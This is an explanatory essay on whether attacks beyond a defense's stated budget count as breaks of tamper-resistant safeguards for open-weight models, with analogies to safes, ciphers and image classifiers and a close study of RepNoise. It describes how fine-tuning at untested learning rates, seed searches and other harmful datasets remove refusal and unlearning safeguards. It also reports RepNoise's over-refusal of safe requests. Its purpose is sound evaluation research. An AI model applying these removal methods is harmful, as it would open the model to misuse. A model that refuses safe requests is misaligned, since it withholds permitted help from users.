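# Do attacks beyond a defense's stated limits count as breaks? The dispute over tamper-resistant open-weight AI models

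## Stated attack budgets and what it means to break a defense

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine how a language model turns input text into output text. For several years, researchers have been trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards into such models, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them or at least make removal expensive. The developers of these safeguards usually promise resistance only within stated limits on the attacker's training steps, data, methods and settings. Critics then remove the safeguard, often by exceeding those limits, and people dispute whether this counts as breaking the defense.

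### Why a public release changes the problem

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. It can also fix flaws in the one copy that everybody uses. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model on a private or rented computer, where the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but the user can leave it out. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore count safeguards inside the weights among the few remaining ways to limit misuse.

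The developer also can't take a release back. If a safeguard fails a month later, every downloaded copy stays vulnerable, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The safeguard has to be built into the weights, which the user controls. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe research on safety tools for these models as limited and list 16 unsolved technical problems.

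### What happens in fine-tuning

Tampering means altering a released model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Most fine-tuning is harmless. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, for example, and this freedom is a large part of why people want open weights.

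Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text sequences, each cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts every next token, and the program measures the error and calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce it. Then it moves all the weights slightly in that direction. In its simplest form the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

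where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient (the calculated direction in which the error grows) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. With a very low learning rate the model hardly changes. With a very high one the updates overshoot and can wreck it. The person running the training picks the learning rate beforehand, along with the batch size and other settings, collectively known as hyperparameters. A random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the order in which it reads the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different places, and Qi and colleagues found published attacks that failed with one seed and succeeded with another.

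Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds almost 16.8 million numbers, LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. It trains only their 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original count. This mainly saves memory, so fine-tuning can run on more modest hardware. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, name LoRA as one reason tampering has become more accessible.

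### Refusal, unlearning and the WMDP test

Most of the dispute concerns two kinds of safeguard. In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. The model may still contain the information requested, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. In unlearning, developers train the model to lose particular knowledge, hoping that an attacker who gets past the refusals will find nothing useful.

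It is hard to tell from outside whether the knowledge is gone. Qi and colleagues propose checking by fine-tuning the model on text unrelated to the supposedly forgotten subject. If the knowledge returns, the earlier training had only hidden it, since the new text could not have taught it.

The standard measure for unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It is a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so the test can be public without serving as a manual. The original paper describes 4,157 questions, but the current version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

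Random guessing scores 25%, so developers of unlearning methods try to lower a model's score to about that level and keep it there. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. Scores in between are harder to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions without any knowledge of biology. A model whose score rises from 25% to 45% under attack may have recovered dangerous facts, or it may have become better at taking tests.

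### A defense claim as a formula

With these pieces one can write down what the developer of a tamper-resistant safeguard is claiming:

For every attack a in A with cost(a) ≤ B: S(a(θ)) > τ

Here θ is the released model and a(θ) is the model after the attack. S is a safety score, and τ (tau) is the threshold above which the developer considers the safeguard intact. For WMDP, S can be the share of questions the model gets wrong, which is 0.75 under random guessing. A is the class of attacks the claim covers, and B is the limit on the attacker's resources. Together, A and B make up the stated budget.

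Tamirisa and colleagues come close to this form in the paper that introduced TAR, one of the best-known defenses. They assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps", and ask for a high safety score after a broad range of strong attacks.

The number of steps and the amount of data belong in B because an attacker needs more money or time to exceed those limits. The range of learning rates and other hyperparameters belongs in A, as does the kind of attack (full fine-tuning, LoRA, deleting selected weights, or interfering with activations). Exceeding a limit in A may take no extra money or time, since an attacker can try another learning rate by changing one number. When Qi and colleagues changed how the learning rate rose and fell during a published attack, the new version needed about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the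 same as the original. A defense that holds only for certain settings may therefore stop an attacker who has not thought of the others, but it does not make the attack too expensive for anyone.

The formula makes a claim about every attack in A, but nobody can run them all, since learning rates, seeds and data sets combine without end. Developers test a sample, which can refute the claim but at best makes it plausible. Because the claim covers every attack, an average is the wrong summary. Suppose nine attacks leave a model at 27% on WMDP and a tenth brings it to 65%. The average is just under 31%, which looks like a success, yet an attacker would use the tenth. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because defenders cannot choose the attacker's seed.

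Two conditions about usefulness accompany the formula. First, the released model has to remain good at ordinary tasks. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that otherwise a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Second, the attacked model should remain capable. Hossain and colleagues count an attack on refusals only if the model keeps most of its general ability, and in their main results they allow a drop of at most 10% on a standard knowledge test. Without that condition, they found models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the competence that would make compliance dangerous.

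### Three objections in one word

Critics who say they have broken a defense may mean that its claim is false. Showing this requires an attack that belongs to A, stays within the budget B and pushes the safety score to the threshold or below. Such an attack is an in-budget break, and one is enough to disprove the claim, however many other attacks failed.

They may instead mean that the developers claimed more than they tested. The developers might claim resistance to "fine-tuning attacks" in the abstract but test only four learning rates and one data set. A successful attack with a fifth learning rate would then refute the abstract but not the experimental result. Much of the dispute in such a case is about which of the two counts as the defense's claim. Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should either explore the whole range of attacks their wording covers or narrow the wording to fit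 their tests. That seems right to me as a rule for authors, though it leaves open what a reader should conclude about the defense itself.

A critic can also accept a claim as true but object that B is smaller than the budget real attackers have. The evidence for this is an out-of-budget attack, one that exceeds the stated limits or uses a method the claim excluded. Such an attack matters for judging how useful the safeguard is, but not for judging whether the claim is true. A safeguard with a small budget may still be useful. Qi and colleagues grant that this may be so even if it only survives harmless fine-tuning by people who aren't trying to remove it.

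The three objections call for different evidence, and published papers often don't include enough of it to tell them apart. Hossain and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, report that papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers estimate that the best defenses withstand several hundred. The gap could come from false claims, loose wording, or testers using methods the developers had excluded.

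### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory releases a model after trying to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The laboratory claims that fine-tuning the model for up to 500 steps, at a learning rate within a published range, will not raise its score on the WMDP biology questions above 35%.

A critic who raises the score to 62% in 400 steps, with a learning rate inside the range, has shown that the claim is false. A second critic who needs 700 steps to reach 62% has not, provided the score was still at or below 35% at step 500. The second critic should check this, because the first 500 steps of the run are themselves a 500-step attack. If the laboratory promised in a press release that the model "cannot be fine-tuned for misuse", the 700-step attack does refute that promise. And if the people the laboratory worries about can easily run 700 steps, the safeguard offers little protection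 against them, even if the paper is accurate.

Small changes to this example would change the verdict. If the first critic had used a learning rate outside the range, the attack would fall outside A and the claim would stand, even though 400 steps is fewer than 500. If the 400-step attack works with only one seed in five, finding that seed might take five runs, or 2,000 steps in all. The successful run is an in-budget break if the laboratory meant 500 steps per run, but the search went over budget if it meant 500 steps in total. The per-run reading is more natural for open weights because everyone downloads the same model, and once one person publishes the settings that worked, later attackers may need only one run.

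### Why steps are a poor unit of cost

The laboratory's claim has another hole in it, which is that it never fixed the size of a step. The number of tokens an attack processes is

tokens = steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence

With 64 sequences of 512 tokens, 500 steps come to 500 × 64 × 512 = 16,384,000 tokens, or about 16 million. Other choices give very different totals for the same 500 steps:

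| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Tokens in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 4.1 million |
| 32 | 512 | 8.2 million |
| 64 | 512 | 16.4 million |
| 128 | 512 | 32.8 million |
| 64 | 2,048 | 65.5 million |

So the second critic could double the batch and process the same data in 350 steps. The result might differ, because fewer and larger steps train a model somewhat differently. But if the attack still worked, it would now fall within the budget without using more data.

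Published attacks with the same number of steps can differ widely in how much data and computation they use. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 500-step attacks with batches of 32, 64 and 128 sequences, so some used four times as many sequences as others. Qi and colleagues estimated that six attacks of 1,000 steps each took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, an almost sixfold range. An attack with more steps can also use less data. In a survey of earlier tests, O'Brien and colleagues list one paper with up to 3,000 steps at one sequence per step and another with up to 500 steps at as many as 128 sequences per step. The 3,000-step test covered at most 3,000 sequences, while the 500-step test covered up to 64,000.

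Tokens are a better unit, but still an incomplete one. The same 16 million tokens require roughly ten times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion-parameter one, and a token count doesn't measure how relevant the text was or how hard it was to obtain. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 305 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At that rate, 16 million tokens would take a little under an hour.

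Tamirisa and colleagues suggest a natural ceiling for the budget B, since an attacker able to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost could instead train a model without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A budget of 16 million tokens is about 0.003% of that, so a wide range of attackers could exceed it many times over and still spend far less than training a new model would cost.

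## How safes, ciphers and image classifiers handled the same question

Long before anyone tried to make open-weight models tamper-resistant, safe makers, cryptographers and image-recognition researchers had to decide what to call an attack that exceeds a defense's stated limits. Their answers look very different at first, mainly because the three groups promise different things.

### Safes: a rating in minutes

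A burglar with enough time and equipment can get into any safe. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) therefore compares safes by how long a break-in takes, what resources it requires and how much evidence it leaves. American jewelers and their insurers rely on ratings from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organization. The lowest of UL's ten classes for burglary-resistant safes is TL-15, where TL means tool-resistant and 15 means 15 minutes.

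For a TL-15 rating, UL's testers attack a sample safe with drills, grinding wheels, hammers and chisels. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers work from the manufacturer's drawings and have 15 minutes of net working time. They succeed if they make an opening of six square inches. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) limits the attack to the door and front face. A buyer who also wants the other sides protected needs a different class, TL-15X6.

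Drilling through the door of a TL-15 safe in an hour doesn't show that UL's rating was wrong, because the rating covers only 15 minutes of attack. Cutting through the back in five minutes doesn't contradict the rating either, because it covers only the door, though the owner may have needed a different safe. Getting through the door in ten minutes with the listed tools would be an in-budget break. UL can withdraw its label when a product falls short. In July 2000, according to the jewelry trade magazine JCK, UL warned that two safes marked TRTL-15X6 might not give the expected protection and suspended the manufacturer's use of the label.

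Fifteen minutes of resistance is worth paying for because the longer the door holds, the more likely burglars are to flee or meet the police. The laboratory conditions also favor the attacker. JCK cites security experts who think a typical burglar could need three or four times as long as UL's testers, or 45 to 60 minutes. But Blaze warns against treating the rating as a guaranteed minimum, since someone may invent a better tool after the test. UL reviews listed products every seven years partly for this reason.

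An attacker can also attack the lock instead of the steel, and UL rates locks separately. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a security researcher who found a way to open almost any safe that has a Securam Prologic electronic lock. The method exploits a feature meant for locksmiths and needs no specialized hardware. A timed test with drills doesn't measure this kind of weakness, so even if such a safe's tool rating is accurate, the owner could be unable to tell from it how quickly a thief could get in.

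### Ciphers: broken but safe to use

Cryptographers use the word "break" much more broadly. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker can always try every possible key, which is called brute force. Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* defines a break as a weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attack that needs 2¹¹⁰ encryptions would count as a break, even if it also needed an unrealistic amount of storage or of unencrypted text known to the attacker.

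The rule for ciphers follows the same logic as the rule for safes, though it seems to be the opposite. The designer of a 128-bit cipher in effect promises that no attack takes less work than brute force, so any attack that does falls within the cipher's stated limits. Schneier calls such a weakness "certificational", meaning that the cipher does not perform as advertised, whether or not anyone can use the weakness to read a message.

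The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, shows how little such a break may mean for users. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the first attack that recovered the key of full AES-128 faster than brute force. It needed about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations instead of 2¹²⁸, a saving of a factor of

2¹²⁸ / 2¹²⁶·¹ = 2¹·⁹ ≈ 3.7

At a billion billion operations a second, brute force would take about 11 trillion years and the new attack about 3 trillion. Nate Lawson, a cryptographer, told The Register (2011) that the research was groundbreaking but did not compromise AES in any practical way. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger said much the same about their own result.

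Schneier (2011), in *New Attack on AES*, advised current users not to switch but wanted the standard strengthened, because its safety margin was smaller than people had believed. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and Schneier proposed 16 rounds for AES-128 instead of 10. Schneier argued that published attacks only improve over time and that a cipher is easiest to change before anyone has built a system around it. In the comments, Schneier also agreed that organizations with data to protect for decades should use more rounds or another algorithm. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and wait for a better attack, and the sender can't get that copy back.

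### Image classifiers: a bound called epsilon

The closest precedent for the dispute over open-weight models comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. In the 2010s researchers found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier give a different answer. An input designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Many groups then proposed defenses, usually claiming resistance only to changes smaller than a bound, written ε (epsilon).

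To state such a promise, one has to measure the size of a change. Let x be the picture, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let δ be the list of changes. Three measures, called norms, are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A defense with an L∞ bound then makes this claim about a picture x with the correct label y:

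For every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x + δ) = y

where f is the classifier. In practice, developers report the percentage of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. The choice of norm belongs to the class of attacks A from the earlier formula, and ε plays the part of the budget B.

The norms can disagree badly about which of two changes is larger. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Suppose one attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3 and another draws a short white line by turning 20 black pixels white:

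| Change | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 235.2 | 8.4 |
| 20 pixels by 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 4.5 |

A defense with an L∞ bound of 0.3 covers the shift in every pixel but not the short line. An L1 bound of 50 would cover only the line.

### Attacks that stayed within the bound

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Each was meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. They attacked every defense under its own threat model, using the same norm and ε that the defense had set to limit changes to an image. They circumvented six completely and one partly.

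An attacker usually finds a harmful change by computing the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, and then changing the pixels to increase the error. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of gradient to change a model's weights. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless. Some inserted a processing step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or chained together so many computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Harmful changes still existed within the bound, but the usual search couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradients, averaging over the randomness or restating the search problem.

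Under attack, four of the six fully circumvented defenses classified 0% of pictures correctly, and the other two 5% and 9%. (Four of the six figures are for the defense without an additional kind of training that its developers had proposed combining with it.) The partly circumvented defense classified 55% correctly. Of the two defenses whose claims survived, one classified 47% correctly and the other only 15%. The claims for the 15% defense survived because its developers had already tested it against a strong attack and reported a similarly low figure. The defenses used different pictures and bounds, so these numbers don't rank them, but they do show that a weak defense can be described more accurately than one that looks stronger.

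Athalye and colleagues noted that it is often easy to beat a defense by violating its threat model. They stayed within the threat model to show that the original evaluations were inadequate and the resulting security claims incorrect. But they also recommended using attacks outside the bound to check a developer's own tests. If an attacker may change a picture without limit, accuracy should fall to zero. If a developer's attack fails even then, the attack is faulty, and its failure with smaller changes is no evidence of a strong defense. The same check would make sense for fine-tuning. A developer whose attacks fail even with a huge budget should suspect the attacks before crediting the safeguard.

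In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defenses, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. Later work on language models had similar problems.

### The same defense under another norm

One of the two defenses that survived the 2018 study came from Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT. They generated adversarial examples during training and taught the classifier to label them correctly. Their public challenge for the MNIST version allowed attackers to change each pixel by at most 0.3.

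Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit. Their attack kept the L1 and L2 sizes of the change small but let individual pixels change as much as necessary. They made the altered pictures using undefended classifiers of the same design, then tested the pictures on the defended classifier. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 test pictures. The largest pixel change in the successful pictures averaged 0.999, more than three times the limit and almost the whole range from black to white.

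They also argued that the changes were hard to see, which would make the limit look arbitrary. The evidence for this is thinner, because the pictures they displayed came from a gentler version of the attack that succeeded only 39.9% of the time, and they judged the distortion by looking at examples. Still, they showed that an attacker could achieve much the same goal in another way, and that L∞ alone is a poor measure of what people notice.

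Mądry's group couldn't simply have chosen a larger limit. When Sharma and Chen repeated the training with a limit of 0.4, accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. At 0.5 no training method could succeed, because an attacker could erase the digit by turning every pixel the same medium gray. The limit of 0.3 was roughly where the method stopped working, and nobody had derived it from what a forger or vandal would do.

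Many researchers still considered the original claim intact. Athalye and colleagues cited the L1 attack as evidence that the training gave limited protection under other norms, but said that their own experiments did not invalidate the developers' claims. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also cited the attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their paper criticizes the L∞ rules at length, but still describes the MNIST defense as unbroken within them despite many attempts.

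### The rule and the complaint against it

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the prevailing practice. If a defense paper claims resistance to L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack has to succeed with L2 changes below 1.5 to count as a break. Succeeding with small L∞ changes is "important and useful research", because the system may turn out to have little practical value, "but is not a break of the defense". A footnote cites Sharma and Chen's attack as one that deliberately goes beyond a threat model.

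Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, who both helped develop the attacked defense, were among the paper's co-writers, so they had an interest in this rule, but the argument for it doesn't depend on who made it. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a defense is often either trivially easy or impossible to refute. An attacker with no limits can replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a defender who hasn't fixed the limits can say that any successful attack didn't count.

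Under the same rule, defenders may restrict how much an attacker can change, but they should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. They also have to design attacks against their own system and tune the settings, because existing attacks with default hyperparameters may fail for reasons unrelated to the defense's strength. By this standard, a claim that a model resists fine-tuning only at certain learning rates is precise enough to test, but it resembles a test with default settings more than a limit on the attacker's power.

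Gilmer and colleagues accepted that researchers could score attacks within the bound, but asked who the attacker would be. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the video or add a large border because viewers will tolerate it. Papers often justified their defenses by the danger of someone subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal with no knowledge of machine learning could knock the sign over, and that would work every time.

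They then tested Mądry's MNIST defense under a condition they found more plausible, that the digit must stay recognizable. An attack that changed only the background pixels reduced accuracy to 0%. Another drew a randomly oriented line across the picture. It required no access to the weights or training data, and half the time it caused a mistake within six tries. Both attacks were far outside the bound, so neither refuted the original claim. But they took so little effort that an attacker of this kind would probably lose little by ignoring the bound.

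Carlini and colleagues concede that such bounds don't match real threats well, but argue that the bounded problem is still useful to work on because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That is a good reason to do the research, but it gives little support for deploying the result, because passing the easier test doesn't imply passing the harder one. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, had helped to introduce the bounded version as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other settings. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions didn't seem to carry over.

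They didn't demand that a defense stop everything, however. They praised an earlier spam filter designed to catch deliberately misspelled words. It still made mistakes, but it helped because spammers were using that trick. On this view, a limited defense is useful if its limits match what some real attackers do, and its developers should be able to name at least one real system where attackers behave that way.

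### When the defender moves only once

The order in which the attacker and defender move matters, as does the size of the bound. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who can see an attack before choosing a defense has a large advantage, because they can collect examples and train against them. Spam filtering works this way, with spammers and defenders repeatedly adjusting to each other.

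Photo-protection tools put the defender in the opposite position. People use programs such as Fawkes and LowKey to slightly alter their photos before posting them online. If a company trains a face-recognition system on these photos, the alterations are supposed to stop it from recognizing the same people in later, unaltered pictures. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) showed that the company can train a system specifically to resist the alterations. The company can also wait, because a better model developed later may be unaffected by them.

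A user can apply an improved tool to new photos, but not to the copies that the company already has. A protection tool might therefore pass every test at release and still fail to protect its users. To keep working, its alterations would have to defeat systems that nobody had built when the user posted the photo. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this paper, and Carlini later worked with Qi and colleagues on testing open-weight safeguards.

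### What carries over to released weights

All three fields came to judge attacks against the specific claim made for the defense. A safe is claimed to resist certain tools for a set number of minutes, a cipher to take as much computation to break as brute force would, and an image classifier to withstand changes up to size ε in a given norm. There's no obvious reason to treat tamper-resistant safeguards differently. Whether a true but limited claim is useful, though, depends on conditions that released weights often don't meet.

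A safe's 15-minute rating makes sense because burglars have limited time at the scene. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it for months, fail repeatedly and start again from a fresh copy without anyone noticing, so nothing forces them to stop after the 500 steps a defense was designed to resist. Burglars also usually need longer than UL's testers did, whereas outside testers have often removed a model's safeguards in fewer steps than its developers claimed they would withstand.

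The owner of a safe can replace a lock, and a company can retrain a classifier on its own servers. Cryptographers build replacement into the design. Carlini and colleagues explain that cryptographers assume the attacker knows the algorithm and keep only the key secret, and a key is easy to change if it leaks. A safeguard inside public weights has no such secret, and the developer can't replace it in copies already downloaded. Posted photos and intercepted messages can't be replaced either. Cryptographers, who have long had to worry about stored messages, ask for a safety margin of trillions of years. The nearest equivalent for open weights is the ceiling that Tamirisa and colleagues suggested, the cost of training a model without safeguards, and today's stated budgets are far below it.

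Fine-tuning budgets are also hard to compare because steps vary in size, whereas a minute is the same in every safe test and cryptographers can compare an attack with brute force by counting operations. Agreeing on a better unit would not be enough, because in image classification ε was a precise, shared unit and still measured something that few real attackers had to limit. A useful budget for fine-tuning would have to measure what attackers run short of, which might be computing power, suitable data or the skill to find settings that work.

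## RepNoise and the learning rates it was tested on

RepNoise, short for Representation Noising, is an early defense meant to stop people from fine-tuning a public model to answer harmful questions. In its developers' main tests, it held up against training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But they ran those tests at only three learning rates and reported that a higher rate defeats the defense. Learning rates don't appear in their formal threat model, which describes the attacker's goals and abilities. So people can disagree about whether an attack at a higher rate breaks the defense or merely exceeds its limits.

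### Strong and weak resistance

Three months before RepNoise appeared, its developers, Domenic Rosati, Jan Wehner and colleagues, proposed a standard with four conditions for defenses of this kind in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). A defended model should resist harmful fine-tuning, stay about as good at ordinary tasks, resist fine-tuning on harmful examples that its developers never saw, and still allow harmless fine-tuning. The last condition is optional, but Rosati and colleagues argued that without it many people with harmless purposes would want to remove the defense.

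They distinguished two degrees of resistance. Let θ_t be the model after t steps of harmful training, f a score for how harmful its answers are, and φ (phi) the highest score the developer will accept. Then:

- Strong resistance: f(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t
- Weak resistance: f(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t up to B

Strong resistance means that no attack succeeds, however long it trains the model. Weak resistance means that no attack succeeds within B training steps, and the developer tries to make B larger than the number of steps attackers can run. They thought that strong resistance would need a theoretical argument, which makes sense because every experiment has to end.

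Both definitions count only steps, but a model might stay below φ for 1,000 steps at one learning rate and pass it within 100 at another. To show weak resistance, developers therefore have to measure B at the learning rate that is best for the attacker. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* similarly recommends that researchers test the full range of learning rates, from those so low that the model learns nothing to those so high that training ruins it.

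The team's own experiment was much smaller. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, to make harmful answers less likely, and then attacked it with 300 harmful questions and answers. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated the model's answers at 1.22 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the same as the original model's score before any attack. But by then the model was producing strings of unconnected words, and it seemed unable to learn a harmless task either. The team also noticed that the outcome depended on the learning rate, and they expected attackers to try several. They concluded that their results showed neither strong nor weak resistance. They wanted much longer attacks and a wide range of training settings before claiming weak resistance.

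### Turning harmful text into noise

A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat). The activations that each layer passes on form a representation of the text, which encodes the information extracted from it so far. Ordinary safety training seems to leave the representations of harmful text largely intact and only make the model avoid using them, so a little fine-tuning can bring the harmful answers back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, tried to destroy these representations instead.

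They trained the model to minimize a sum of three terms:

L = L_harmless + a · L_noise − b · L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. L_noise measures how much the representations of harmful answers differ from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so training pushes those representations toward noise in every layer. The numbers a and b weight the second and third terms.

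The training data consisted of 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The developers left the question out of the two loss terms that target harmful text, because the model still has to understand a question to refuse it.

Their reason for adding noise comes from information theory. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an input X affects the output Y only through a representation Z, then

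I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The output can't contain more information about the input than the representation does. If Z were noise, unrelated to X, the right side would be zero and the model could no longer respond to the harmful text. But real training removes only some of the information about X from Z, and the inequality doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could restore it.

The training procedure also doesn't fully match this argument. Rosati and colleagues compare a batch of representations with a batch of random numbers. A batch can look random as a whole even though each text still produces its own distinct pattern, just as a well-encrypted message looks random but still contains the original text.

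The full method worked better than versions with one term removed. After the strongest attack in the main tests, it left the model with a harmfulness score of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the term that raises the error on harmful answers.

### What the developers tested

The attacks used BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm. The developers fine-tuned the model once through 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, then used an automatic classifier to score its answers to new questions. The middle learning rate was twice the lowest, and the highest was about 2.7 times the lowest. Before any attack, both models scored 0.05.

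| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Lowest | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Highest | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Qi and colleagues summarize this result by saying that the model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But the table reports average harmfulness scores, not refusal rates. An average of 0.12 could mean that about one answer in eight is plainly harmful, or that many answers are slightly harmful.

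Whether these scores count as resistance depends on the threshold φ. The team's earlier paper suggested setting φ at the original model's score before an attack. That score was 0.05, so RepNoise would fail all six tests. The paper also described a looser threshold, which a defended model meets if it ends up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. RepNoise meets it easily, but the team had written that doing so shouldn't count as a real defense. Dismissing a drop from 0.74 to 0.12 seems too harsh, but if a developer doesn't fix φ in advance, the same result could be judged a pass or a failure.

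The defended model also remained usable. It scored 45% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 46% for the original, and learned several harmless tasks just as well. When the developers left five kinds of harm out of the defensive training and then used them in attacks, harmfulness scores stayed at or below 0.14. However, the defended model was overly cautious, fully complying with 71% of requests that sound dangerous but are safe, down from 88%.

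Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the three learning rates arbitrarily. At lower rates even the undefended model didn't become harmful, and at much higher ones its text often became incoherent. An appendix tests eight more rates. RepNoise scored no higher than 0.16 at any of them, although at three the attacked model no longer wrote fluent text. But the two highest of these rates differed by a factor of five, and the developers found a successful attack between them. With 10,000 examples, it raised the score to 0.74, about the same as for the undefended model. Training on the examples twice at the highest of the three main rates also worked.

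A footnote in the RepNoise paper warns that stronger attacks with a thorough search for settings can succeed, and the limitations section names higher learning rates and more data as the main weakness. The paper explains that the main results leave out the successful attacks in order to show conditions in which other methods had worked.

### Whether the limit belongs to the budget

The formal threat model in the RepNoise paper describes an attacker who fine-tunes the public weights on harmful data and succeeds if the harmfulness score passes a threshold φ. A defense is viable if this takes more steps than the attacker can run. The threat model doesn't specify a number of steps or a range of learning rates. The number of steps used in the experiments is also uncertain, because the paper gives the batch size as eight in one place and four in another. Training once on 10,000 examples would take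 1,250 steps with a batch size of eight and 2,500 with a batch size of four.

The developers did state one limit prominently, restricting their claim in the abstract and introduction to harmful data from the same distribution as the defensive training data, meaning data from the same kind of source. Attacks with other data are therefore out-of-budget, and the developers ran some themselves. Fine-tuning on 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06. When they used toxic text at the lowest learning rate, the defended model scored 0.63 and the undefended one 0.40, so the defense made the outcome worse.

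These attacks greatly reduce the claim's value, though they don't refute it. An attacker can choose any harmful data, and Rosati and colleagues concede that defenders are unlikely to have examples that closely resemble it.

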